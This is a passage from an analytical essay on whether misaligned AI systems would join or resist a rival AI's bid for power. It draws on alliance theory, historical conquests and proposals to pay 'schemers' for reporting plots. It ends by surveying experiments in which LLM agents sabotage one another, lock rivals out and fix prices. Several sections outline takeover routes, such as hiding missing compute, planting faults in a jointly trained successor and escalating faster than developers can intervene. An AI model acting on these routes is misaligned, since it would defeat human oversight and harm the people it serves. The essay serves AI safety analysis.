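People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their word to protect future business. Fearon uses two gunslingers to explain why that fails here. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust a truce, because a threat to retaliate later is useless if the victim will be dead. Similarly, B could not punish A for cheating after A had deleted it.

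### Why this favours resistance

B's reward for joining A depends on A keeping its promise, whereas resisting mostly defends what B already has. For the same reason, Walt expected bandwagoning alliances, but not balancing ones, to require sacrifices as proof of good faith.

The defenders have commitment problems too. C may promise to fight and then leave the fighting to B and D. After A's defeat, C and D could join forces against B. But if they destroyed B, each would face an equal with no third system to help it, so both have some reason to leave B alone.

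The commitment problem should be worse among AI systems than among states if AI systems' power shifts faster. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human abilities. Goldstein expects these systems to keep getting stronger as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster if they improve themselves. People would therefore have little reason to trust a bargain struck today, and B has the same problem with A's promise of a share.

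In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI system that people could still shut down, and that offers them a large part of the universe in return for letting it grow. They advise against the deal, partly because the system probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. This is hard to reconcile with their expectation that misaligned systems would collude and divide the universe among themselves, since B would have no more reason than people do to trust A to keep its word out of honour. Both claims can be true only if AI systems can make promises binding in ways that people can't.

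### Reading each other's code

A's assurances prove little, since they cost it nothing. A might instead let B inspect its code and weights for a disposition to pay.

B would have to establish that the program A shows it is the one A runs, and that A won't change it after winning. B would also have to understand the program, but training leaves a system's strategies spread across billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to tell reliably from those numbers whether the system would keep a promise. Even if B could read one copy perfectly, another copy with A's old goals might be running on a rented server and could break the deal after the victory.

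Goldstein also notes that AI systems often behave unpredictably in circumstances unlike those of their training. A has never controlled the world, so its behaviour so far, including in tests, is not a good guide to what it would do if it did. A itself might be wrong about whether it would keep its promise.

Inspection is also risky for A, because code open enough to reassure B would also show B how to attack A. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians believed, and the Russians might have compromised over Korea and Manchuria if they had known it too. But explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

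But B doesn't need certainty. In the simple model's first example, it would have joined at a k of 0.43. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is honest, and that an inspection would expose half of all dishonest systems and never misjudge an honest one. If A passes, the chance that A is honest rises to about 46%, which is enough for B to join. Even a mediocre inspection could therefore change B's decision, particularly if B has little to lose.

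### Merging goals and building a successor

AI systems might not need promises if they no longer had separate interests. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post, compared AI systems with companies. Two companies that want to co-operate can trade, which means paying to negotiate and enforce contracts. They can instead merge, but then they have to keep managers and employees working for the company rather than for themselves.

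Dai thought AI systems could avoid this second problem when merging by building a joint successor of the kind Ruthenis describes, which would pursue a weighted average of their goals. The successor would have no reason to cheat, because its goals would be the ones they had agreed on. Each original system would have to check it only while it was being built, which Dai thought much easier than proving what program an existing system runs. He suggested that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one.

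A successor that maximises a weighted average of two systems' goals can give all the resources to one of them. Suppose A wants paperclips, the weaker B wants staples, and each values every extra unit of resources as much as the last. If the successor gives paperclips a weight of 70% and staples 30%, it will make only paperclips, because each unit of resources scores 0.7 as paperclips and 0.3 as staples. To get a 70–30 split, the two systems could have the successor maximise 0.7 log(paperclips) + 0.3 log(staples), or they could write the split into its goals directly. If B overlooked this, it would get nothing even though A had kept the agreement.

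Current systems don't have goals written as formulas, so A and B have nothing obvious to average. They would have to train a successor and check that it had learned the agreed goal. But if A is bidding for power against its developer's wishes, training has already failed once to instil the intended goal. It could fail again and produce a system loyal to neither A nor B. A might also plant a fault in the training data that B isn't clever enough to find. The compromise system in *AI 2027* works because its designers are far better at instilling goals than human developers are.

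The two systems could at least make cheating harder. They could build the successor on hardware that both can watch, transfer their resources a little at a time, and shut down only after the successor controls more than either could have hidden. If A kept one small copy in reserve, that copy would face a much stronger opponent. But this would take months if training takes as long for A and B as it does now. They would also have to do it before the bid, because A would have no need to agree once the bid succeeded. Before the bid, though, their developers could still notice the missing computing power.

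Dai also considers systems that merge by replacing their own goals with a shared one. This works if they can verify the changes, for example with the help of a trusted third party. He notes that the merging might stop when only two groups remain, because no third party would be left to help. If A and B are plotting against everyone else, they lack a trusted third party from the start.

The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AI systems would need laws to keep peace among themselves and that the same laws would protect human property. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that systems able to merge wouldn't need laws for this. He also pointed out that a system that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. So if B's developer has kept control of B, B probably can't offer A a merger. The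 same control might prevent B from merging with C and D, unless their developers had made all three controllable in the same way.

### Paying in stages

If A can't credibly promise a large share later, it could hand over small shares as it gains power. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European states that gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes let their rivals take compensating gains.

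In the earlier example, A has 45 units of capability and B, C and D have about 18 each. Suppose A and B overpower C and capture its hardware undamaged. If A keeps the hardware, it has 63 units and B can't make it keep its promises. If B takes all of it, A still has 45 units against B's 36 and D's 18, so B and D together could stop A from cheating. But if A and B then turn on D, B loses its last possible ally. Afterward B can defend itself only if it holds about half of everything, or if defending is much easier than attacking. An offer of half would therefore be safer for B to accept than an offer of a fifth, because with half B could enforce the bargain itself. A would be reluctant to offer that much to a rival with 18 units.

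Even an equal division might not last. Fearon shows that no division is safe if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as shares of what they are dividing. Suppose a war would cost each side a tenth of the whole, or 20 points combined. If A wins 55% of the time when it strikes first and 45% when B does, the difference is 10 points, so some division can hold. If the figures are 80% and 20%, the difference is 60 points, and at least one side will want to attack under any division. Fearon doubted that states often face such a large first-strike advantage, and he found that leaders in July 1914 didn't reason this way, although they believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first. AI systems that could delete each other through an undiscovered software flaw may come closer to having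 such an advantage.

Staged payment also requires that the help come in small pieces. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more. Fearon thinks this distrust may have contributed to a war that neither side wanted. He adds that such a conflict can occur only if the smallest possible concession produces a large jump in military strength. B's help might be this sort of concession, because access to its company's network could be worth a great deal to A within hours, and B couldn't easily grant that access in stages.

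### What people could offer instead

People, or the systems defending them, could also offer B a reward for refusing to help A, reporting A, or admitting that its own goals differ from its developer's. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses such deals with misaligned systems that are too weak to have much chance of taking over but could help prevent attempts by stronger ones. (A *schemer* is a system that pretends to share its developer's goals.) In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies the subject at Redwood, says the systems needn't be conscious for this to work, as long as they respond to incentives.

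Credibility is again the problem. After people had won, they might see no reason to spend anything on paperclips for the system that helped them. B has particular reason to doubt their promises, because developers control most of what it sees and routinely lie to AI systems in tests. No law protects an AI system from fraud. A developer could even offer B a deal, learn what B knows, wipe its memory and start again.

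In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies make AI systems both short-term and long-term offers. Short-term offers, such as computing time or an agreement not to run copies of the system on certain inputs, require little of the company and are easier to verify. Long-term promises could include resources to spend after the danger has passed. He would mainly reward key information, such as evidence of misalignment, and suggests that a system with convincing evidence might direct the spending of $1 billion, provided the spending didn't make a takeover more likely. He also proposes that if a system helps people to its own disadvantage without any agreement, its developer try to reward it generously enough that it doesn't regret helping. He opposes threats and punishments.

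Finnveden thinks people would struggle to buy off a united group of AI systems that always wanted more. If people sincerely offered half of all future resources, he guesses they would have a 50% chance of following through, and the systems might discount the offer by another half because they couldn't trust the evidence. The offer would then be worth about 12% of everything to the systems, perhaps enough to prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success. He hesitates to recommend giving up so much for that benefit.

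A much smaller offer would win over systems with different goals. Suppose twenty equal systems plan to seize the world and divide it evenly, with a 50% chance of success. Each can expect at most 2.5% of the world, and less if it doubts that the others will share. With Finnveden's discounts, an offer of just over 10% would be worth more than that to any one of them, and one informer might be enough to stop the plot. Finnveden thinks that people and AI systems "start out on a similar footing" because both find it hard to make credible promises, so a serious effort by people could tip the balance.

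Part of that effort would be to make human statements easier to believe. *Being honest with AIs*, a post by Finnveden on Redwood's blog, suggests that a company choose a string of characters and never lie to an AI system when that string is present. Under Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, the company would filter the string out of users' messages, allow only designated staff to use it, log each use and report on compliance every quarter. It would also save the weights of every model it had deployed, so that it could compensate those models later. B might suspect that the policy itself was fake, although Forethought hopes that advanced models will be able to tell real public discussion from an invented record. Finnveden adds that a takeover is most likely when AI systems understand the world well, which is also when they are best able to recognise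 a genuine offer.

It is less clear that people would be organised enough to make the offer and honour it. A reader of Finnveden's notes objected that no company can guarantee how people will treat its old models in the distant future, because it may not have the power to decide. Finnveden suggests transferring the promised resources to a foundation that would pay them out. He roughly estimates that if a leading company promised 10% of its shares for such payments, the chance of a takeover would fall by about 0.14 percentage points. Most of the inputs are guesses, and the estimate leaves out the costs.

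### Whose promise B has more reason to believe

The unsigned essay *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* compares the two offers in a simple model. Suppose people have a 60% chance of winning if B sides with A and a 70% chance if B sides with them. B values people's reward at 50, after allowing for the chance of non-payment, and values A's victory at 10 even if A pays it nothing. Siding with people is then worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38. Siding with A gives B a 40% chance of getting both that 10 and A's payment, so B must value the payment at more than 85 for A's offer to be better. If people's chances are only 30% and 40%, a payment worth a little over 27 is enough. People's promise is therefore worth more when B can see that they are likely to win, so stronger defences make it more attractive even if the reward stays the same.

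According to the essay, if B has about human ability, it would probably trust people more than some unknown, more advanced system that might take power later. People can make their promise openly and start building a record of keeping such promises, and many would find it easy to be generous in a very rich future. A later system has promised B nothing and may have no interest in rewarding it. The comparison looks worse for people if B is much more capable than they are and is dealing with an existing system as capable as itself, because the two might talk in secret, understand how each other makes decisions, and change their own code to make a promise binding.

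If B's developer plans to retrain it, B has little to protect and would weigh A's promise against the goodwill of people who have so far promised it nothing. The developer could change that by saving B's weights or agreeing to pay it.

A is at a great disadvantage because it has to persuade every system that discovers the plot, whereas people may need only one to report it. Finnveden gives an example where three systems decide independently and each has a 20% chance of co-operating with people. The chance that at least one co-operates is about 49%, and it rises to about 73% if better offers from people raise each system's chance to 35%. If the three are near-copies that always decide alike, the same offers raise the chance only from 20% to 35%, and A has to make only one promise convincing.

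## What the history of states shows

Waltz, Walt and Schweller all drew their theories from the history of states, and other scholars have since tested them against more of that history. Some tests record which side each state took, while others record whether any state came to dominate the rest. The two kinds of test can give different results, because one determined opponent may stop a conqueror that most other states have joined, and a conqueror may beat a coalition of all its neighbours.

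### Alliances in the Middle East

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt studied the alliances that Middle Eastern states formed between 1955 and 1979. He found that states allied against a threatening power more often than they sided with it, and that threats explained their choices better than shared ideology, foreign aid or one state's meddling in another's politics.

Schweller accepted that the survey of the region's alliances was the most thorough yet, but he doubted that it could settle the question because it covered only states already under threat.

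According to *Bandwagoning for Profit*, other scholars then repeated Walt's finding without its conditions. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called bandwagoning rare, but he also defended the American deployment against Iraq in 1990–91 with a domino argument. He said that if Iraq had kept Kuwait, it might have seized the other Gulf states, and Syria, Jordan, Yemen and Lebanon might then have given in.

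Walt's survey is therefore fairly good evidence of how B would respond if A threatened to delete it, but almost no evidence of how B would respond if A left it alone and offered it a share.

Other critics thought Walt had focused too much on foreign threats. Steven David argued that leaders in poorer countries often fear a coup or a rebellion more than an invasion, and may side with a hostile foreign power to protect themselves at home. Walt could reply that such leaders are still opposing the greatest danger to their survival. *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis* (Carter, 2022) tested several explanations of this kind statistically and found that weak states do ally with aggressive neighbours when they face an external threat, especially during political strife at home.

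For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to a coup may be retraining or deletion by its developer. If Carter's pattern carries over, the systems most likely to join A would be weak ones within A's reach whose developers were about to replace them. Carter advises states that want to preserve the existing order to find and help unstable weak states before an aggressor recruits them.

### How often one state came to dominate

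The historian Paul Schroeder reviewed European history in 1994 and, as Fiammenghi reports, denied that balancing, however defined, was the most common response to a powerful state. Schroeder emphasised other responses, including "hiding", in which a state keeps out of the way and hopes the danger passes.

Some of Waltz's defenders answer that Schroeder's evidence doesn't refute him, since he didn't claim to predict each government's choice. If one state resists strongly enough to restore the balance while three others hide, his theory's prediction is still correct. Britain's determination to stop Napoleon also counts against the view that balancing against him was weak. This reading of the evidence is more hopeful for people facing a power bid, because they need only enough resistance to stop it, even if most others don't resist.

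Balancing doesn't help much if conquerors often won anyway. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out that scholars had drawn almost all their beliefs about the balance of power from modern Europe and the twentieth century. They assembled eight case studies from other times and places, covering the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. They treated a group of states as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it.

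In these cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate. That alone would have refuted the theory, so Kaufman and colleagues also applied a more generous test. They checked whether states at least tried to balance, by forming alliances, building up their strength or copying the leader's methods, even if those attempts failed for other reasons.

The research supplemented the cases with a database covering most of known international history. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019), a blog post about the research, reports the main finding that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common across more than forty groups of states over 7,500 years. Europe was exceptional because no single power ever dominated it for long, while most other groups of states moved toward domination by one power over time.

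The book counts decades, not bids for power, so its 50% figure is not the chance that a bid succeeds. A single conquest that lasted four centuries would add forty decades to the unbalanced side, while several failed bids might fall within one balanced decade. Still, the result shows that balancing does not reliably prevent domination over the long run. Long-run reliability matters for AI because a single irreversible success would make domination permanent.

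Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a blog post summarising its author's review of four books on the subject, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the combined evidence rules out the strong versions of the theory. A weak version is still tenable, but only if it separates the pressures Waltz described from his prediction that they produce a balance.

Levy and Thompson showed that even the European pattern of balancing holds for dominant land powers but not for naval ones. Some theorists expect balancing only among states that share land borders and have no powerful outsider to protect them. AI systems that share networks might resemble states with a common border, but no one has tested the theory on anything like them.

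### Europe from 1933 to 1941

The political scientist Robert Kaufman thought Europe after Hitler took power in 1933 should have been an easy case for Walt's theory. Germany was strong, close to its victims and extremely dissatisfied, and Hitler had given ample warning of his aims. But Britain and France responded slowly and tried to appease him. Kaufman blamed democracy, which he thought delays and weakens balancing. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. When Germany carved up the rest in March 1939, the democracies responded vigorously.

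Schweller finds this reply convincing, and it probably works as a defence of the theory. But it is less reassuring about safety, because it means that states can behave just as Walt predicts and still take six years to recognise the most dangerous government in Europe. The other states found many ways to avoid resisting.

| State | What it did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and France | Waited, then resisted from 1939 | Each hoped that somebody else would bear most of the cost |
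| Italy | Moved toward Germany from 1936 and declared war on France in 1940 | Mussolini wanted to control the Mediterranean |
| Hungary | Aligned its foreign policy with Germany's by 1939 | Germany gave it land taken from Czechoslovakia |
| Romania | Joined Germany's side | It wanted protection from the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria |
| Japan | Joined Germany's side in 1940 | German victories had left French and Dutch colonies in Asia exposed |
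| Soviet Union | Made a pact with Germany, then fought it from 1941 | It gained territory and time, until Germany attacked |

Italy is the clearest case of a state joining for gain. Mussolini expected more freedom and appreciation from Hitler than from Britain and France, because Germany supported his ambitions in the Mediterranean and they did not. Waltz had argued that states are safer and more appreciated on the weaker side. Italy lost, but Schweller points out that it lost because its side became the weaker one once the United States entered the war.

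An appeal to a common danger can fail, as Britain's appeal to the Soviet Union did in 1940. The British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance of power because German expansion threatened both countries. Stalin answered that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would do what he could to prevent its return. A misaligned B might give the same answer if people asked it to defend an order in which they could retrain it whenever they liked.

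*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) explains why the great powers rushed to war together in 1914, while Britain and France waited in the 1930s. In both periods several great powers depended on one another, but their leaders had different beliefs about warfare. Before 1914 leaders thought attacking was easier than defending. An ally might therefore collapse quickly, so each state felt bound to follow its partners into war, however reckless they were. In the 1930s leaders thought defenders had the advantage. They expected that an ally could hold out alone for a while and that fighting would be slow and expensive, so it made sense to leave the fighting to somebody else. After German troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, for example, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's opportunity to take the lead.

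Leaders were wrong about the balance between attack and defence both times. The explanation could still apply to AI systems, because it depends on beliefs rather than armies. B has a reason to wait if it thinks C could hold off A for months, but a reason to help at once if it thinks A could destroy C in an afternoon and would then be too strong to resist. Better defences may therefore make each system safer on its own while making a coalition slower to form. A belief that attacks nearly always succeed would speed up the coalition, but it could also draw B into a war that C started needlessly.

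The Soviet Union and the United States, two of the countries that did most to defeat Germany, entered the war against it only after Germany or its allies attacked them. Resistance eventually succeeded, but it depended on the aggressor making a huge mistake.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

Waltz cited China's Warring States period as evidence that states compete in similar ways everywhere. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Victoria Hui points out that this competition ended when one state, Qin, conquered all the others. She compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815 to explain why similar beginnings led to opposite results.

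For about three centuries, Chinese states behaved much as Waltz would expect. An alliance checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BC, another power checked it in 632, and the next few states that tried to dominate also failed. Qin, on the western edge, was then fairly weak and started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BC.

From 356 BC, Qin reorganised itself for war. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability, registered and taxed individual households, gave land to farmers and conscripted the male population. It started 51 of the 95 great-power wars between then and 221 BC, and won 47 of them.

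Qin's victims knew they could balance against it, as Waltz prescribes. From the 330s BC, diplomats urged the six other leading states to unite against Qin. But only eight of Qin's 51 wars met an allied response. Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances, and the other three won victories too small to stop it. Meanwhile, the six attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars that Hui counts. She says her counting rules understate this, because they leave out many wars between states that had already lost great-power status.

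Greed was part of the reason, since each state wanted its neighbours' land. The six also had trouble seeing which state was most dangerous. For decades the obvious threat was Qi, in the east, and Qin encouraged the others to unite against it. An alliance crushed Qi in 284 BC. Qin stood out as the main threat only after that, when one of the states best able to resist it was in ruins. Balancing against the wrong state had made Qin's eventual conquest easier. B, C and D could make the same mistake if they joined forces against the most conspicuous AI system while a less visible one caught up.

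Qin also broke up coalitions deliberately. In 312 BC it was weaker than either Qi or Chu, which were allies. Qin's king offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was about half a kilometre) to abandon the alliance. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. Chu angrily attacked Qin twice while Qi stayed out, and was defeated both times. It also lost 600 *li* of its own land and two cities.

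Chu's king accepted the bargain with no means of enforcing it, which counts against the argument that rivals will refuse a share because they can't trust the rising system to deliver it. One ruler's bad judgment doesn't prove that AI systems would be so careless, but the rising system needs only one rival to make the same mistake. Qin asked Chu only to stop helping Qi, not to fight on Qin's side.

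By about 257 BC, Qin held roughly half the territory. Fiammenghi expects rivals to give up before that point, but Qin's had not entirely done so. In 247 BC an allied army under a single commander, a general from the state of Wei, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks conquest became more or less inevitable only after this, and she warns against treating calculations of relative strength as if they settled the outcome.

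Until 236 BC, Qin took land piece by piece, so that no single seizure seemed worth a great war. It then switched to rapid conquest because the adviser Li Si feared that delay would let the other states recover and unite again. Qin bribed officials to prevent a last alliance and took the remaining states one at a time, from Han in 230 BC to Qi in 221 BC. An AI system that had been seizing one company at a time could make the same switch once it had enough computing power to defeat all the rest combined.

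On Hui's account, Europe kept its balance of power in good part because its would-be conquerors were badly organised, and it might otherwise have gone the same way. The French kings and the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain and Austria, hired expensive mercenaries, borrowed money they couldn't repay and sold public offices. They could win battles, but had trouble keeping what they took or profiting from it. Napoleon came closest to repeating Qin's success, after the French Revolution had removed the old system. But his methods were so new that they alarmed everyone, whereas Qin's reforms looked like a more thorough version of what its neighbours were already doing. A's preparations might look equally ordinary if every developer was improving its systems quickly and buying more computers.

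Hui's argument rests on two cases, chosen because they ended differently, so it can't establish how often divided rivals lose. It does show that states that wanted to survive could fail to unite, even after arguing for generations about whether to do so.

### Rivals who divided up other continents

People may also suffer from a bargain among several strong AI systems, not only from a single winner. Robin Hanson hoped that AI systems' laws would protect people too. A reader replying to Wei Dai's post on AI co-ordination compared this hope to the advice of an imagined Native American prophet who, when the Europeans came, told their people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that kept the Europeans from conquering one another. The advice would have been disastrous, because although the European powers fought each other constantly, they divided much of Africa,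 Asia and the Americas among themselves more or less peacefully, and often cut their local allies out of the final settlement.

Europeans treated weaker neighbours similarly. In 1500 France and Spain, bitter rivals, secretly agreed to seize the kingdom of Naples and split it. They soon quarrelled over their shares, and fought over Italy with only short breaks for nearly sixty years, as Schweller recounts. But their quarrel didn't give the king of Naples his throne back. Likewise, if A and B fell out after taking control from people, their conflict would probably come too late to help people.

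Hui writes that European rulers seldom broke diplomatic rules openly with one another and didn't massacre defeated armies as Qin did. But they used brutal methods against the colonial populations they regarded as uncivilised. This further weakens Hanson's hope, because it shows that strong states can have effective rules and apply them only to each other.

Rivalry among strong states has sometimes protected weak ones. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a shared border. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the peoples whom Europeans colonised had no control over European shipyards or armies, while people build AI systems, choose their training and own the computers they run on. People could use those advantages before any bargain was complete. The colonial record does rule out the idea that rivalry would be enough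 protection without them.

### Distance, time and defensible ground

Bribery, greed and mistakes about which rival is most dangerous don't depend on having an army or a capital city, so they could all affect AI systems. Other parts of the historical record depend on physical facts about states. Most of the ways AI systems differ from states make conquest easier.

Distance used to protect weaker states, because an army loses strength the farther it marches from home. Conquerors also eventually find that holding more land costs more than it brings in. Qin got around this by taking nearby territory first and using it as a base for the next campaign. Distance wouldn't weaken A, but expanding might still get harder, because stolen computers need electricity and repairs, and A would need the people paying the bills not to notice unusual charges.

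Conquerors also have to govern people who resent them. Qin managed this better than the European monarchs because it could turn a defeated state into an ordinary province, with officials who collected taxes and raised troops. A could be running copies of itself in a captured data centre within hours, and it wouldn't have to win their cooperation. Kaufman and colleagues expect one state to dominate more easily when it can use what it captures to grow stronger, and AI systems may be an extreme case. Few governments could make a province useless to an invader, but the defenders' best response might be to wipe or disable their own hardware before A reached it.

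Time may be the most important difference between these cases and an AI system's bid for power. Qin's conquest took 135 years from its first reforms, and even Hitler's neighbours had several years to change their minds, so alliances could fail repeatedly and form again. AI systems would negotiate faster, but some of the delay in the 1930s came from waiting for evidence of Hitler's aims, and faster thinking doesn't make evidence appear sooner.

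Defensible ground probably mattered less to states than people suppose. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography. Mountains may have kept the Greek cities apart, but they didn't prevent the Medes from uniting in Iran. The Aegean Sea hindered Persia, while the Romans travelled easily across the Mediterranean. How much a barrier helped depended on the attacker's technology. An isolated network might likewise protect B only until A found an employee willing to carry a memory stick inside.

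In Europe, new powers on the edges, notably Russia and the United States, repeatedly joined the struggle and helped to restore the balance. New AI systems could arrive much more often, perhaps every few months, and could be stronger than the existing ones. This might favour the defenders, because A would have to stop other developers from training new systems as well as defeat B, C and D.

If A succeeded, its rule might also last longer. The Oxford University Press post argues that lasting domination has needed some form of legitimacy, shared institutions and the restraint not to overreach, because rulers depend on other people's obedience. Qin's First Emperor had to force exhausted subjects into his armies and building projects, and when he died they rebelled. His dynasty collapsed fifteen years after the conquest, though the next one rebuilt the empire. A would not grow old, and it could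 rely on copies of itself that had no reason to revolt.

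## What current AI systems do when they can take sides

Nobody can rerun Qin's conquest with one detail changed, but researchers can put the same language model into the same conflict hundreds of times. In most of the experiments so far, models advise or play governments. In a few, AI agents come into conflict over tasks of their own. (An agent is a model that can run programs and take many steps without a person approving each one.)

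### Models that advise governments or play them

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* uses the terms of alliance theory most directly. It tests seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 of them about alliances, and the researchers swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. In each alliance scenario, the model recommends that a state either balance or follow one alternative policy. Balancing here includes building up the state's own strength. The alternative is bandwagoning, buck-passing or power maximisation, in which the state tries to dominate the others.

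This format can show whether a model prefers balancing to each alternative, but not whether a model that rejects balancing would rather join the stronger side or leave others to oppose it. A rival system would have all of these options at once.

The models' recommendations differed in all four subject areas of the benchmark, most of all on military escalation and intervention. Models also often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If a country's name can change a model's advice, B's response to A might depend partly on descriptions of A or its developer in B's training text, as well as on A's strength or plans.

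Such questions have no correct answers, as noted in the benchmark's paper. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about Waltz and Walt, so one that recommends balancing may be repeating textbook theory. The model also faces no consequences if its advice is bad.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested models in a simple conflict game. In each round, two agents running on the same model choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. Their instructions rank the outcomes from best to worst: attacking an opponent that does nothing, peace, a war that both start, and doing nothing while the opponent attacks. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320 games.

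| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with three agents | 81.3% |
| The same, with two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| The same, with two agents that can send messages | 42.5% |

Games with three agents ended in war more often than games with two, which seems to support Waltz's view that two powers keep the peace better than several, but some of the increase is arithmetic. If each agent independently had a 41% chance of attacking, 65% of two-agent games would end in war, and adding a third such agent would raise this to 79%. The agents tended to choose alike, so a third one should have added less than that. The rest of the increase may reflect fear, since agents in three-player games wrote more about their vulnerability and about striking first.

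The game with a known end most resembles a bid for power. An agent in the last round has no future co-operation to lose by attacking, and an opponent that expects this has reason to attack earlier. If A expected its bid to succeed, it would be in a similar position to the agent in the last round.

Messages reduced the number of wars by about a third, even though the agents could break their promises. That is encouraging for rivals who need to trust one another. But the remaining wars were more often attacks on an opponent that had held back, so reassurance may also have made some agents easier to surprise. The game can't show which side an agent would take, because an agent can only attack or do nothing.

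In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight AI models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, Canada, Russia and NATO in 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. Adl and Williams expect NATO's members to leave restraining the United States to one another. In their theory, resistance succeeds only once enough members take part, and the three large rivals in the simple model faced the same problem.

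All eight models became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenlanders' right to decide their own future returned escalation almost to its starting level. This fits Walt's claim that intentions matter as well as power. But a model playing the United States can also escalate, by pressing harder, so the result doesn't show that the others united against it. The models could draw on years of commentary about the real dispute. A limited budget also kept Adl and Williams from completing the simulation.

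The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of the games that Adl and Williams counted, and only three of the eight models did so in any game. The most successful, DeepSeek V3.2, worked entirely through Denmark. That is an uncomfortable precedent for people who might be in Greenland's position while A negotiates with B.

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances in private and often break them, so their choices are closer to the one B would face. Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used language models to detect alliances from what Diplomacy players wrote. A developer might use a similar method to look for collusion between AI systems, but the study doesn't show which alliances the models themselves would choose.

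Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had agents running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 form teams for shared tasks. They called an arrangement stable if no agent preferred a different team. Over 2,400 trials, 41.8% of arrangements were stable with ordinary prompts and 73.2% with a prompt that led the agents through the comparison step by step. They argue that stability depends mainly on whether an agent gives the same answer when it faces the same choice twice. These agents had no enemy, and the language models are old, but inconsistency would matter a great deal to a coalition against A. In the simple model, B resisted only if it was about 94% sure of each partner, and it couldn't be that sure of a partner whose copies gave different answers.

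Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini work through strategic scenarios and react to one another's moves. From this evidence, which he calls anecdotal, he hypothesizes that AI systems would trade dozens of moves a day while probing for advantage, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation can be drawn into a spiral. If he is right, B might end up in an alliance or a war with A through hundreds of small decisions, leaving its developer no obvious point at which to intervene.

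### Agents with conflicting tasks

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a review by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes experiments that involve no government. In one, researchers gave three copies of the same model the job of rewriting one piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and then sabotaged one another's work, for example by disabling accounts and disguising harmful programs as somebody else's.

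Each model went through this 120 times, for up to four hours each time. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. With Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, 98% of conflicts ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never ended. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to step in.

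These agents had incompatible goals, as A, B, C and D do, and Mythos 5's truces are encouraging. But the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. If A did the same, its rivals would have to trust its goodwill, because they could no longer resist. The agents' goals were also shallow. An agent that finds it has contradictory instructions can sensibly ask the people who gave them, whereas a system that wanted its goal for its own sake would have nobody to ask. Anthropic's categories for the outcomes also don't show whether two agents ever joined forces against the third.

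Co-operation came much more easily when it was profitable. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately, and even when they couldn't, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The agents co-operated against the interests of their customers, much as Ruthenis expects AI systems to co-operate against the interests of people. But no agent was trying to rule the others, and none had to trust a partner with its survival.

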